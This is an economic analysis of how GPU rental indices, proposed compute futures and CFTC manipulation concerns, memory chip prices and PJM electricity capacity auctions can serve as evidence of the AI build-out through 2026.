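The best clues to demand from miners came from outside the GPU market. The price of ether was public every minute, so an analyst could check whether card prices followed it. In February 2021, Nvidia also began to sell cards whose software roughly halved their mining speed. The extra amount that buyers paid for a similar card without the limit was a direct measure of demand from miners.

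Mining is a much smaller problem for H100 rents in 2026, because the coins people still mine with GPUs earn too little to cover the cost of an H100. But mining did have a lasting effect on supply, since CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, began as an Ethereum mining company.

### How the indices differ

| Index | What it records | Length of rental |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | Hourly rental costs at neoclouds | On-demand |
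| Ornn | Completed transactions only | Spot |
| SemiAnalysis | Monthly survey of over 100 buyers, sellers and providers | One year |

The exchange operator CME wants to use indices from the startup Silicon Data for futures. CME Group's *Compute Futures* describes them as neocloud indices, which leave out the hyperscalers. The Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) has chosen Ornn's index for a rival product and presents that index as the first to use only actual transactions. SemiAnalysis reports the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its survey answers and checks those answers against deals, some of which it arranged itself.

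On-demand prices move in steps because providers usually keep a fixed rate until their machines are nearly full or too empty. SemiAnalysis therefore regards utilisation, the share of machines in use, as the better short-term indicator of demand, and finds that posted prices often move only after contract prices have. A posted price can also be meaningless in a shortage, when a provider may list an H100 at $2.50 but have none to rent.

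An index of transactions avoids phantom offers, but when no GPUs are available to rent, it may rest on a few, possibly unusual, deals. A survey can cover the private contracts that account for most of the spending, but its readers have to trust the respondents, many of whom gain if others believe that prices are rising. SemiAnalysis also sells its fuller data to subscribers, so it has a financial interest in criticizing rival indices.

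Trackers' prices can differ severalfold because they cover different products. In 2025 Microsoft's cloud listed a machine with one H100 at about $7 an hour, four times the one-year contract price that SemiAnalysis recorded that October. Hyperscalers charge more partly because they bundle storage, security and other services, and large customers negotiate discounts that don't appear in list prices. Prices also vary by chip generation. In early 2026 some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for Amazon's B200s, when an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour.

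Identical machines can rent at different hourly rates because the rental periods differ. Suppose an H100 costs $2.90 an hour on demand today and everyone expects this rate to fall by 30% over the next year, purely from ageing. The rate would average about $2.44 over the year, so a provider should accept roughly that much an hour for a one-year contract. An analyst therefore cannot infer anything about scarcity from the 46-cent difference.

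CF Benchmarks (2026), which launched another neocloud H100 index in July, acknowledges that no single transparent reference price for this capacity is widely established. An analyst does best to follow one index over time and use the others to check its direction. None of the indices is well suited to detecting a chip restriction. A rule that stops Chinese companies from renting abroad should push rents down in the data centres they leave and up inside China. A worldwide average would dilute the first effect and miss the second.

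### Why storage does not tie futures to rents

A futures contract on GPU rents would provide a public price for compute up to three years ahead, which no index offers. In most commodity markets, storage limits how far a futures price can differ from today's price. If oil costs $70 a barrel, and holding it for six months costs $2 in storage and $2 in interest, a six-month future should not trade much above $74. At $80, a trader could buy oil, store it, sell the future and collect a nearly certain $6. Traders who do this push the two prices closer together.

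Compute can't be stored, so a GPU-hour that nobody uses is lost. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, compares AI computation with electricity, which also has to be used as it is produced. Electricity futures work well despite this, but spot prices can spike, and Xing cites research that found peaks of more than 100 times the normal level.

Without storage, a futures price F for a date T has two parts:

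F = E[S] + π

E[S] is the rent that traders expect at T. The risk premium, π, is what one side pays the other to take on uncertainty, and it can be positive or negative. Neoclouds and the banks that lend against their GPUs would lose money if rents fell, so they want to sell futures, which pushes F below the expected rent. AI companies would lose money if rents rose, so they want to buy futures, which pushes F above it. Bessembinder and Lemmon's 2002 model of electricity markets, which Xing applies to AI, relates the premium to how much demand varies and how lopsided the risks are. When a rare but enormous price spike is possible, buyers worry more than sellers, and F tends to exceed E[S].

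Suppose that the on-demand rent is $2.80 and a future for the same month next year trades at $2.30, or 18% less. Ageing at 30% a year would by itself reduce the rent to $1.96, so the lower futures price doesn't necessarily mean that traders expect a glut. Because $2.30 is about 17% above $1.96, they may expect the market to become tighter by that amount. Or they may expect no change, with nervous buyers paying a premium of 34 cents. Distinguishing between these explanations would take years of futures prices to compare with the rents that followed.

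The purchase price of a chip provides a looser link. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that in a competitive market the hourly rent should match the chip's price spread over its life, plus interest. *To Store or To Regenerate?* prices a B200 at $40,000. If the chip loses 30% of its value in the first year and the owner needs a 10% return, it has to earn $16,000 that year, or $1.83 an hour, before accounting for the server, electricity or idle time. If 2028 futures were priced far above this kind of cost, companies could profit by buying chips and selling the futures, which would bring prices down. Because companies need time to obtain chips and power them, this limits the prices of distant futures more than near ones, and barely limits either when chips are sold out.

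A high forward price can also signal either a large build-out or a constrained one. Traders will bid up compute for 2028 if they expect strong demand, or if they expect too few factories, power lines or chips. CME Group (2026) advertised its contracts as a window into future AI spending, but a high price alone does not show which of these traders expect.

### The CME contracts and their rivals

CME announced two futures on 11 August 2026, one on Silicon Data's H100 index and one on its B200 index. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out the terms. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for an average month, and CME planned to list 36 consecutive months. The contracts settle in cash, without delivery of computing time. A buyer at $2.50 per GPU-hour takes on a contract worth $1,825 and receives $365 if the index settles at $3.00. Trading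 was due to start on 5 October.

ICE also plans to list futures on Ornn's index. On 3 September, Nodal Exchange and the startup Compute Desk announced cash-settled futures on Compute Desk's rental index (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*).

The exchanges also had to decide what a unit of compute is. According to Li and colleagues, CME and Silicon Data proposed in May to convert every chip into H100-hours at fixed rates, but the final contracts treat the H100 and B200 separately. *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the prediction market Kalshi also prefers separate contracts. This design is better for analysts because a fixed conversion rate would become inaccurate whenever one chip aged faster than another, and separate prices let them compare chip generations.

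### Manipulation and the CFTC's review

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges, asked for public comment ten days after CME's announcement. An exchange may list only contracts that traders cannot readily manipulate. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that compute qualifies: companies negotiate most rental prices privately, a few suppliers may have great power over prices, and rates vary widely by provider, region and type of contract.

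Several of the CFTC's questions concern the index itself. It asked how to stop a cloud provider from moving the settlement price by changing a posted rate, steering its GPUs towards or away from a marketplace that the index uses, or making or refusing deals when the price is measured. It also asked whether to allow a contract that settles on data the commission cannot see.

Manipulating the index could be profitable. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 CME contracts, equivalent to 10,000 GPUs for a month. A rise of 10 cents in the settlement price earns $730,000. If the index depends on only 1,000 GPUs rented on demand, the trader could rent all of them for a week by bidding $1 an hour more than everyone else, at an extra cost of $168,000. Two companies with the same owner could raise the index for even less by renting to each other. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School,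 has warned about trades of this kind, according to *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

In the same article, Andrawes Bahou, the chief executive of Compute Desk, warns that indices built on short-term rentals will very probably be manipulated. The argument is sound, but Bahou sells a competing index. CME's side also has interests, since the trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the contracts that settle on Silicon Data's figures.

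Futures could make GPU rental prices less useful as evidence. Distorting a price index earns little until large bets depend on it. After that, an unusual movement in the last days of a month may come from a trader defending a position. The CFTC also raised the possibility that providers might change which rates they publish and how they structure private deals. An analyst could guard against these distortions by comparing the settlement index with one that no contract uses.

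*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that more than 100 responses had arrived by late October. By then CME had missed its launch date. *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (金融界, 2026) reports that on 21 September the CFTC extended its review to 9 November because the product raised "novel or complex" issues. On 4 November CME agreed to extend the review by another 60 days, on the condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading now cannot begin before early 2027.

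No American futures exchange had opened a compute futures market by December 2026, with the possible exception of Kalshi. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that Nodal and another exchange, Architect, were still seeking approval on 18 November. In August, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had questioned the long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product. But in November 金融界 listed Kalshi among the companies that had only announced plans. These reports could both be right if Kalshi's product was a yes-or-no bet on whether GPU rental prices would pass a given level.

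For now, the closest substitute for a public forward price is the gap between one-year and on-demand rents for the same chip from similar providers. If the one-year rate is below the on-demand rate by more than the chip's ageing can explain, customers and providers probably expect the shortage to ease.

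## Memory chip prices and the dollar value of AI spending

Memory prices rose several-fold between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, which helped push up server prices and GPU rents. Much of the rise came from AI demand. The rise also distorts the most widely quoted measure of the AI build-out, the capital spending of the big cloud companies, because a growing share of that spending covers higher memory prices instead of additional machines.

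### How AI demand raises the price of ordinary memory

DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. The ordinary kinds are DDR, used in servers and PCs, and LPDDR, a low-power version for phones that some AI servers also use. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and mounted beside the GPU so that data reaches the GPU faster. NAND flash is slower than DRAM but keeps its contents without power. It stores files in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs), including the large enterprise SSDs in data centres. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

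HBM and DDR5, the current generation of DDR, compete for the same factory capacity. Manufacturers have often said that a gigabit of HBM uses as much capacity as three gigabits of DDR5. If HBM's share of capacity goes from 10% to 20%, the output of ordinary DRAM falls by 11%. With the elasticities used earlier, 0.5 for demand and 0.1 for supply, that alone raises the price of ordinary DRAM by nearly 20%, so phone makers pay more because of AI even though their phones contain no HBM.

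This squeeze weakens when ordinary memory becomes expensive enough. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, then the main type of HBM, cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), a release from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. Because HBM takes three times as much factory capacity to make the same amount of memory, a factory earned about a third more revenue from HBM than from DDR5. A one-third rise in the DDR5 price would erase that advantage, and server DRAM prices rose by 64% in the second half of the year. This calculation is consistent with TrendForce's October 2025 prediction that DDR5 would become the more profitable product in early 2026.

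AI companies also buy ordinary DRAM directly. AI agents run much of their software on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use DDR or LPDDR. 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, found that AI data centres have gone from four GPUs per CPU to two. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks have 1.5 terabytes of DRAM per CPU socket, nearly three times as much as the previous generation.

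### Contract prices from late 2025 to the end of 2026

In October 2025 TrendForce raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in ordinary DRAM contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. Prices then rose much faster. The table shows the change from the previous quarter, as reported in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). The last two columns were estimates and forecasts when TrendForce published them in August.

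| Contract price | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server DDR5 | +93–98% | +53–58% | +13–18% | +3–8% |
| LPDDR5X | +58–85% | +80–85% | +8–13% | 0–5% |
| HBM4 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying the midpoints for server DDR5 gives a rise of about 270% during 2026. Combined with the 64% rise in late 2025, that makes server memory about six times as expensive as in mid-2025. Enterprise SSD prices rose by around 35% in the second half of 2025 and were on course to rise another 235% in 2026, which would bring them to about four and a half times their mid-2025 level.

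The fourth-quarter figures may be too low for DRAM. By December, TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM contract prices to rise by 10–15% in the quarter. At the start of October, it forecast a 15–20% rise for NAND, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), but it cut that forecast to 8–13% in November.

### How much of the revenue growth is price

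Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that NAND revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was around 400% higher than a year earlier, while makers shipped 14% more bits. Dividing the revenue ratio by the shipment ratio (5.00 / 1.14) gives 4.39, so the average price per bit rose by about 340%. If the price had not changed, buyers would have wanted about 140% more flash than a year earlier if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, but only about 50% more if it is 0.2.

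TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that quarterly DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion, while bit shipments rose about 4%. The 4% is growth since the previous quarter, as 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) specifies, so dividing 4.69 by 1.04 to get a 350% rise in the average price would mix yearly and quarterly growth. If bit shipments grew by between 5% and 25% over the year, the average price rose by between 275% and 347%, which still accounts for most of the revenue growth.

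The average price also depends on which products people buy. TrendForce expected fourth-quarter contract prices to rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM, even though it had forecast no change in the price of HBM4, the newest type of HBM. A likely reason is that HBM4, which costs more per bit than ordinary DRAM, was becoming a larger share of sales.

HBM revenue is probably a better guide to physical growth in 2026 than total DRAM revenue, because nearly all HBM goes into AI chips and its price had been much steadier. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, while DDR revenue rose 500%. HBM revenue may become a less reliable guide in 2027, when TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise by 70–140%.

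### Correcting capital spending for memory prices

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) projected that the major cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It projected that memory would make up 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The table sets total spending in 2025 at 100.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 100 | 198 | 297 |
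| Memory | – | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | – | 105 | 95 |

On these figures, total spending triples in two years, but non-memory spending falls by 9% in 2027. How much non-memory spending grew in 2026 depends on memory's share of the total in 2025. If that share was 10%, non-memory spending rose by 17%, from 90 to 105 (with total 2025 spending set to 100). If it was 20%, the rise was 31%. Both are far below the headline 98%.

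The analyst can also value the memory at 2025 prices. Judging by the contract figures, server DRAM cost about four times as much on average in 2026 as in 2025. HBM prices rose much less, so the cloud companies' overall mix of memory might have cost three times as much. In that case, the 93 they spent on memory would have been 31 at 2025 prices, and their total spending would have been 136, which is real growth of 36% if no other prices changed. Real growth would be 28% if memory cost four times as much, and 51% if it cost twice as much.

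Computing power can grow even when real spending falls. If the price of computing power falls by 30% a year, the trend used earlier for GPU rents, a company that spends 9% less on chips still buys about 29% more computing power. Rising chip prices would reduce this gain, and Evertiq notes that expensive memory makes it easier for Nvidia to justify charging more.

### Can memory reach 68% of spending?

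The estimate that memory makes up 47% of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 is believable. TrendForce's later forecasts put world sales of DRAM and NAND that year at about $1 trillion. At a 47% share, the cloud companies would buy about 37% of the world's memory by value if their capital spending is $800 billion, and about 47% if it is $1 trillion. Both figures are compatible with TrendForce's estimate that server modules and HBM take 51% of all DRAM bits, since cloud companies are the largest server buyers.

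The 68% for 2027 is harder to believe. It requires the cloud companies' memory spending to rise from 93 to 202, or 117%. But on 25 November TrendForce cut its 2027 forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Those are increases of 69% and 29% over 2026, or only 56% combined. If cloud companies bought half of all memory in 2026, they would have to buy about 70% in 2027, and everyone else would have to spend 5% less despite higher DRAM prices.

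Prices would also have to rise a lot. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% in 2027. If the cloud companies' purchases grow at that rate, spending 117% more means paying about 71% more per bit. If server DDR5 stayed at its late-2026 price throughout 2027, it would cost only about 21% more than its 2026 average. TrendForce now expects DRAM price increases to shrink each quarter and stop in the second half of the year, while NAND prices fall. Steep HBM price increases could make up part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

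Memory's exact share of spending can reverse the conclusion. If the cloud companies' memory spending grows by 56%, in line with the market, it reaches 145, or 49% of a total of 297. Spending on everything else is then 152, a rise of 45% instead of a fall of 9%. Spending on everything else falls only if memory's share is above about 65%. Companies that pay less for memory than they budgeted might also spend less overall, so the total of 297 may be too high. The 2026 correction is therefore much more reliable than the one for 2027.

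### Other reasons for the price rise

Producers may be holding back supply. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers were still restricting shipments in October, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. A cut that large across the whole market would conflict with TrendForce's forecast that bit shipments will grow in the fourth quarter, so the sources may have meant the supply left over for customers without long-term contracts. Restraint in building new capacity is easier to document. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to open only in 2028, so supply can't respond much to price before then.

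Makers are also retiring older products such as DDR4, the generation before DDR5. The benchmark 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $27.50 in October 2026, or $3.44 per gigabit, compared with $3.00 per gigabit for a DDR5 chip in September. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) shows a larger difference on the spot market in late November, when DDR4 cost $5.34 per gigabit and DDR5 cost $3.77. New AI servers hardly use DDR4, so its high price mainly reflects the shrinking supply. AI is partly responsible for that, since it gives the large makers a better use for their capacity, but they would have phased out DDR4 eventually anyway. Smaller companies are making up some of the lost supply. DRAM revenue at Taiwan's Nanya rose 60% in the third quarter, compared with 24.5% for the industry.

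Some buyers are stockpiling memory. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (July 2026) reported that a shortage of server CPUs had slowed assembly, so DRAM piled up at American cloud companies during the second quarter. The cloud companies kept buying because they expected a shortage in 2027, and PC makers were buying early for the same reason. Revenue figures include this memory before anyone installs it.

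Weak demand for phones and PCs has the opposite effect. Shipments of both fell by about 20%, according to TechRadar, and manufacturers also put smaller SSDs in their machines. AI demand must therefore have grown by more than total demand. But expensive memory caused part of the weakness, so the weakness was not entirely independent of AI demand.

Long-term contracts make average contract prices less sensitive to a shortage. Several American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements in 2026 that limit price increases, and by December such limits covered nearly half of the volume bought. If half of purchases by value have a fixed price and the average rises by 12.5%, the price of the other half has risen by 25%. Spot prices are therefore a more sensitive measure of scarcity, though they cover a small part of the market and traders' inventories can move them. In late November a DDR4 chip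 cost $42.71 on the spot market, 55% more than the October benchmark.

### The November 2026 fall in NAND prices

GPUs and storage are complementary goods because a server needs both, so a buyer who cannot get one has less use for the other. A restriction that raises the price of GPUs in China can therefore lower the price of flash storage. TrendForce's November forecast may be an example.

At the start of October, TrendForce still expected enterprise SSD prices to rise faster than in the previous quarter. By mid-November, it had lowered its fourth-quarter price forecast for all NAND and predicted a fall of up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, with every category declining from the second quarter. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) says the main reason was that Chinese cloud companies cut their SSD orders by more than demand from American ones grew. TrendForce attributed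 the cut to GPU shortages, high inventories and a price war over AI services.

Chinese companies also reduced their orders for server DRAM, but its contract price kept rising. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) explains that North American cloud companies bought much of the freed-up DRAM, while their additional SSD orders were too small to replace the lost Chinese ones. In TrendForce's central forecast, DRAM contract prices do not fall until the first quarter of 2028. A restriction on one country's GPU supply may therefore have no visible effect on the world price of a complementary good if buyers elsewhere are short of it.

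The GPU shortage was only one cause of the weaker NAND market. 第一财经's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026) reported that in July TrendForce already expected supply to loosen in the second half of 2027 because of new factories and weak consumer demand. TrendForce now expects bit supply to grow by 25–30% in 2027. The Chinese order cuts seem to have brought the market's decline forward, perhaps by two quarters.

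Weak consumer demand probably explains more of the immediate fall in spot prices than a GPU shortage, which should have reduced demand for enterprise drives first. Han (2026) reported on 5 November, in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, that suppliers could no longer raise prices, and linked this to weak consumer buying. 东方财富网's *美银：10月中下旬以来NAND闪存现货价格大跌20%* (2026) summarises a Bank of America report that spot prices had fallen about 20% since the second half of October. The bank blamed phone and PC makers, lower orders from large cloud companies, and competition between suppliers. An industry source added that the weakness was mainly in flash for phones and PCs, and that enterprise demand remained strong.

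We cannot tell who restricted the GPUs from the fall in price, even from the part that comes from missing GPUs. Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips on 17 November, after the spot price had fallen and Chinese companies had begun to cut orders, so the halt is unlikely to have started the decline. China also restricts purchases of foreign GPUs, and Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects the depth of the downturn to depend partly on whether those restrictions change.

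High inventories, another explanation for the Chinese order cuts, could themselves result from a GPU shortage if companies had bought drives for servers they then could not build. But a price war and slow growth in AI revenue, which could also explain the cuts, would make companies want fewer GPUs as well as fewer drives. An analyst could distinguish a GPU shortage from weak demand by looking at grey-market server prices in China, which should rise if GPUs are scarce and fall if companies want fewer of them.

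## Electricity, fuel and power equipment prices

Electricity demand measures the physical build-out more directly than spending does, because higher memory prices raise the cost of a server but not the electricity it draws. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts data centres' share of American electricity use at about 4.5% in 2024, after their consumption had more than doubled in five years. Only some of that electricity goes to AI, and grid operators do not separate AI from other computing.

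### Energy, capacity and retail prices

Electricity has three kinds of price. Generators receive the wholesale energy price for each megawatt-hour (MWh) they produce. A grid operator runs the cheapest available plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs usually sets the price for all of them. Generators receive the capacity price for being available, whether or not they end up running. The retail rate on household bills covers both of these prices and the cost of the power lines.

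| Price | Where it varies | When a new data centre affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale energy | By location, when power lines are full | Within minutes of drawing power |
| Capacity | By region, and sometimes by zone | When it enters the demand forecast, often before anyone builds it |
| Retail | By utility and state | Months or years later, as rates catch up with costs |

PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. It forecasts peak demand for a year that starts in June, adds a reserve margin, and buys capacity at auction for a single price per megawatt per day. It normally holds these auctions three years ahead, though recent ones have been held closer to the start of the year they cover. A zone pays more only if power lines can't bring in enough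 spare capacity from elsewhere. For a customer who uses a steady megawatt all day, a capacity price of $325 per megawatt per day adds about $13.50 per MWh.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices and total costs below, and simulated prices for the three auctions with a price cap. The last column uses the market monitor's estimates.

| Year from June | Price per megawatt-day | Simulated price without cap | Total cost | Data centres' share of cost |
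|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7 billion | 64% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 38% |

### Rerunning the auctions without data centres

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates the effect of data centres on auction costs by rerunning each auction with existing and forecast data centres removed from the demand forecast. It then compares the cost at the new price and quantity with the actual cost. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total for 2028/29, or 38%. Over four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

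The same estimate can be reported as two different percentages. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) estimates that data centres added $7.3 billion to the cost of the 2026/27 auction, an increase of 82.1% over what it would have cost without them. That $7.3 billion is 45% of the actual cost.

The effect is so large because supply barely responds to the price. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) point out that including large new loads raised the cost of the 2026/27 auction by 82.1% but the capacity bought by only 0.7%. That implies a supply elasticity of about 0.01, a tenth of the value in the earlier examples. The figures for 2025/26 imply about 0.02. A difference of a few gigawatts, from any cause, can therefore multiply the price.

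Shares estimated in this way therefore need not add up to 100%. A rerun in which PJM kept several gigawatts of retiring coal plants would also show a large saving, and the savings from the two reruns could add up to more than the whole price increase. The monitor's 38% is a reasonable estimate of how much lower the cost would have been without data centres, but it does not mean that other factors caused the remaining 62%.

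The reruns also leave out how plant owners would have responded to a market without data centres. Low prices might have led more of them to close plants, which would have pushed the price back up. The monitor also takes the policy position that data centres should supply their own new generation or buy capacity in a separate auction.

### Forecast and unbuilt data centres

Most of the data centres in these estimates did not exist when the auctions took place. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the 2027/28 auction, about $6.2 billion came from unbuilt ones, according to Utility Dive. Removing the existing data centres instead would probably also have lowered the cost in such a tight market, but the monitor attributes to them only the part of the $6.5 billion that remains after the unbuilt ones are removed.

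The forecasts start from developers' requests to utilities. A developer can apply to several utilities but build at only one site, so the same data centre can enter the total more than once. According to RTO Insider, a trade publication, most current requests may never receive power. PJM (2026) responded by labelling projects in its 2026 forecast "firm" or "non-firm" and letting only the firm ones affect capacity auctions.

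Even the stricter forecast seems to have been too high. In the 2028/29 auction, whose results came out on 14 July 2026, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability target, and it planned a separate "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to fill the gap. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that by early November analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts. That would cut the planned purchase by about nine-tenths, while the auction price stayed at $325.

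State ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the next auction, due in December 2026, until the forecast excluded data centres (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 19 November).

A high capacity price is strong evidence that utilities expect data centres, but much weaker evidence that companies will build them. If developers file speculative requests whenever AI is booming, the price will be high whether or not the projects go ahead, so the likelihood ratio for construction will be close to 1.

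### Rule changes, retirements and modelling errors

Capacity would have become much more expensive even without data centres. Subtracting the monitor's estimates from the total costs leaves $5.4 billion for 2025/26 and $10.1 billion for 2028/29. The second figure is about $200 per megawatt-day, seven times the 2024/25 price, although a price floor of $175 may have raised prices in some places in the rerun.

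PJM changed how it rates power plants for the 2025/26 auction, crediting each type with the power it is expected to deliver when shortages are most likely. The installed capacity offered rose by 11% that year, partly because the Virginia utility Dominion returned to the auction, but the credited capacity of power plants and of customers who agreed to cut their use fell by 9%. Dominion also brought its own demand back, so total cost rose partly because the auction covered a larger area.

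PJM's target has also risen for more than one reason. The target is forecast peak demand multiplied by a factor that reflects the reserve margin and the average plant rating. It rose by 6,295 megawatts for 2027/28 (Langbein, *27/28 BRA Results*, 2025). About three-quarters of this rise came from a 5,250-megawatt increase in forecast peak demand, of which the energy supplier Calpine Solutions attributes 5,100 megawatts to data centres (*PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap*, 2025). Most of the rest came from an increase in the required reserve margin from 19.1% to 20%.

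The target rose by another 3,613 megawatts for 2028/29, but only about a third of the increase reflected higher demand. The rest came from higher capacity ratings for power plants, which raised measured supply as well as the target. Attributing the whole increase to data-centre growth would have overstated that growth about threefold.

Plant owners offered 3,541 megawatts less coal capacity for 2028/29 than for the year before, mostly because of planned closures. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 megawatts, despite a price 11 times that of 2024/25. Lahvis and colleagues blame permitting, equipment shortages, and uncertainty about future demand and auction rules. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the 2027/28 shortfall to data-centre growth combined with global supply-chain problems.

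SemiAnalysis mainly blames the design of PJM's auction, not data centres. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they estimate that errors in PJM's version cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their estimate is compatible with the monitor's because, when supply is almost fixed, a few gigawatts of either modelling error or data centre demand can raise the price steeply. SemiAnalysis sells access to its version of the model, so it has an interest in the dispute.

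### What the price cap hides

The last three auctions all cleared at a price cap that PJM introduced after a complaint by Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The cap was $256.75 per megawatt of installed capacity each time. PJM converts it into a price for credited capacity by dividing it by the rating of a reference power plant, which was 78% for the first of these auctions, 77% for the second and, judging by the price, 79% for the third. Changes in this rating moved the price from $329.17 to $333.44 and then down 2.5% to $325.00, so these movements are not evidence of changes in supply or demand.

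In PJM's simulations without the cap, the price rose from $388.57 to $529.80 and then to $554.72, so the market tightened a lot between the first two auctions and only a little between the last two. The shortfall against the reliability target followed the same pattern, rising from 209 megawatts to 6,517 and then to 6,831. An analyst can use the shortfall to measure how tight the market is when a cap fixes the price.

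The cap also hides where capacity is scarce. Without it, the latest price would have been $776.69 in the zone around Chicago, and the previous price would have been slightly higher in Dominion's Virginia zone than elsewhere. The simulated total cost for 2028/29 without the cap is $29.7 billion, compared with the actual $16.4 billion. PJM notes that its simulation used the offers sellers made under the cap, and that it does not know how they would have bid without one.

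### Energy prices and the January 2026 storm

PJM's wholesale energy prices have risen steeply too, but mostly for reasons other than data centres. The average price increased by 50% in 2025, from $33.74 to $50.73 per MWh. Monitoring Analytics attributes 58.5% of the increase to fuel and other consumables, while average demand grew by 3.7%.

PJM's energy price averaged $72.54 per MWh in the first half of 2026, $20.79 higher than a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes 45% of that increase to penalty prices, which can apply when a power line exceeds its limit and no plant can relieve it, and 35% to fuel. The default penalty is $2,000 per MWh. Most of the extra limit violations on 500-kilovolt lines came during Winter Storm Fern in late January. The monitor also objects that PJM often triggers the penalties by lowering the lines' limits without enough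 justification. Energy cost customers $155 per MWh in January and $40 in March.

News coverage attributed more of the increase to data centres. E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) reported that the total cost of wholesale power rose from $77.78 per MWh in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 in the first quarter of 2026. But according to the monitor's monthly figures, the entire cost of capacity in the first quarter of 2026 was about $18 per MWh, less than a third of the $58.75 increase. Even if data centres had caused that entire capacity cost, most of the increase would have come from energy prices during a cold winter.

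Utility Dive (2026) reports a more careful estimate that data centres added $10.48 per MWh through the capacity market from January to July, or 9% of a total cost of $116.53. The total had risen by $36.96 in a year, so this accounts for at most 28% of the increase. The estimate leaves out any effect data centres had on energy and transmission costs, which is hard to separate from the effects of weather and fuel.

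Local energy prices are more useful than regional averages. On 26 May, 230-kilovolt lines in northern Virginia's Data Center Alley exceeded their limits for several hours. If prices there repeatedly rose on mild days while prices elsewhere in PJM stayed flat, that would be much better evidence of data-centre demand than a high regional average in January.

### The Iran war and fuel prices

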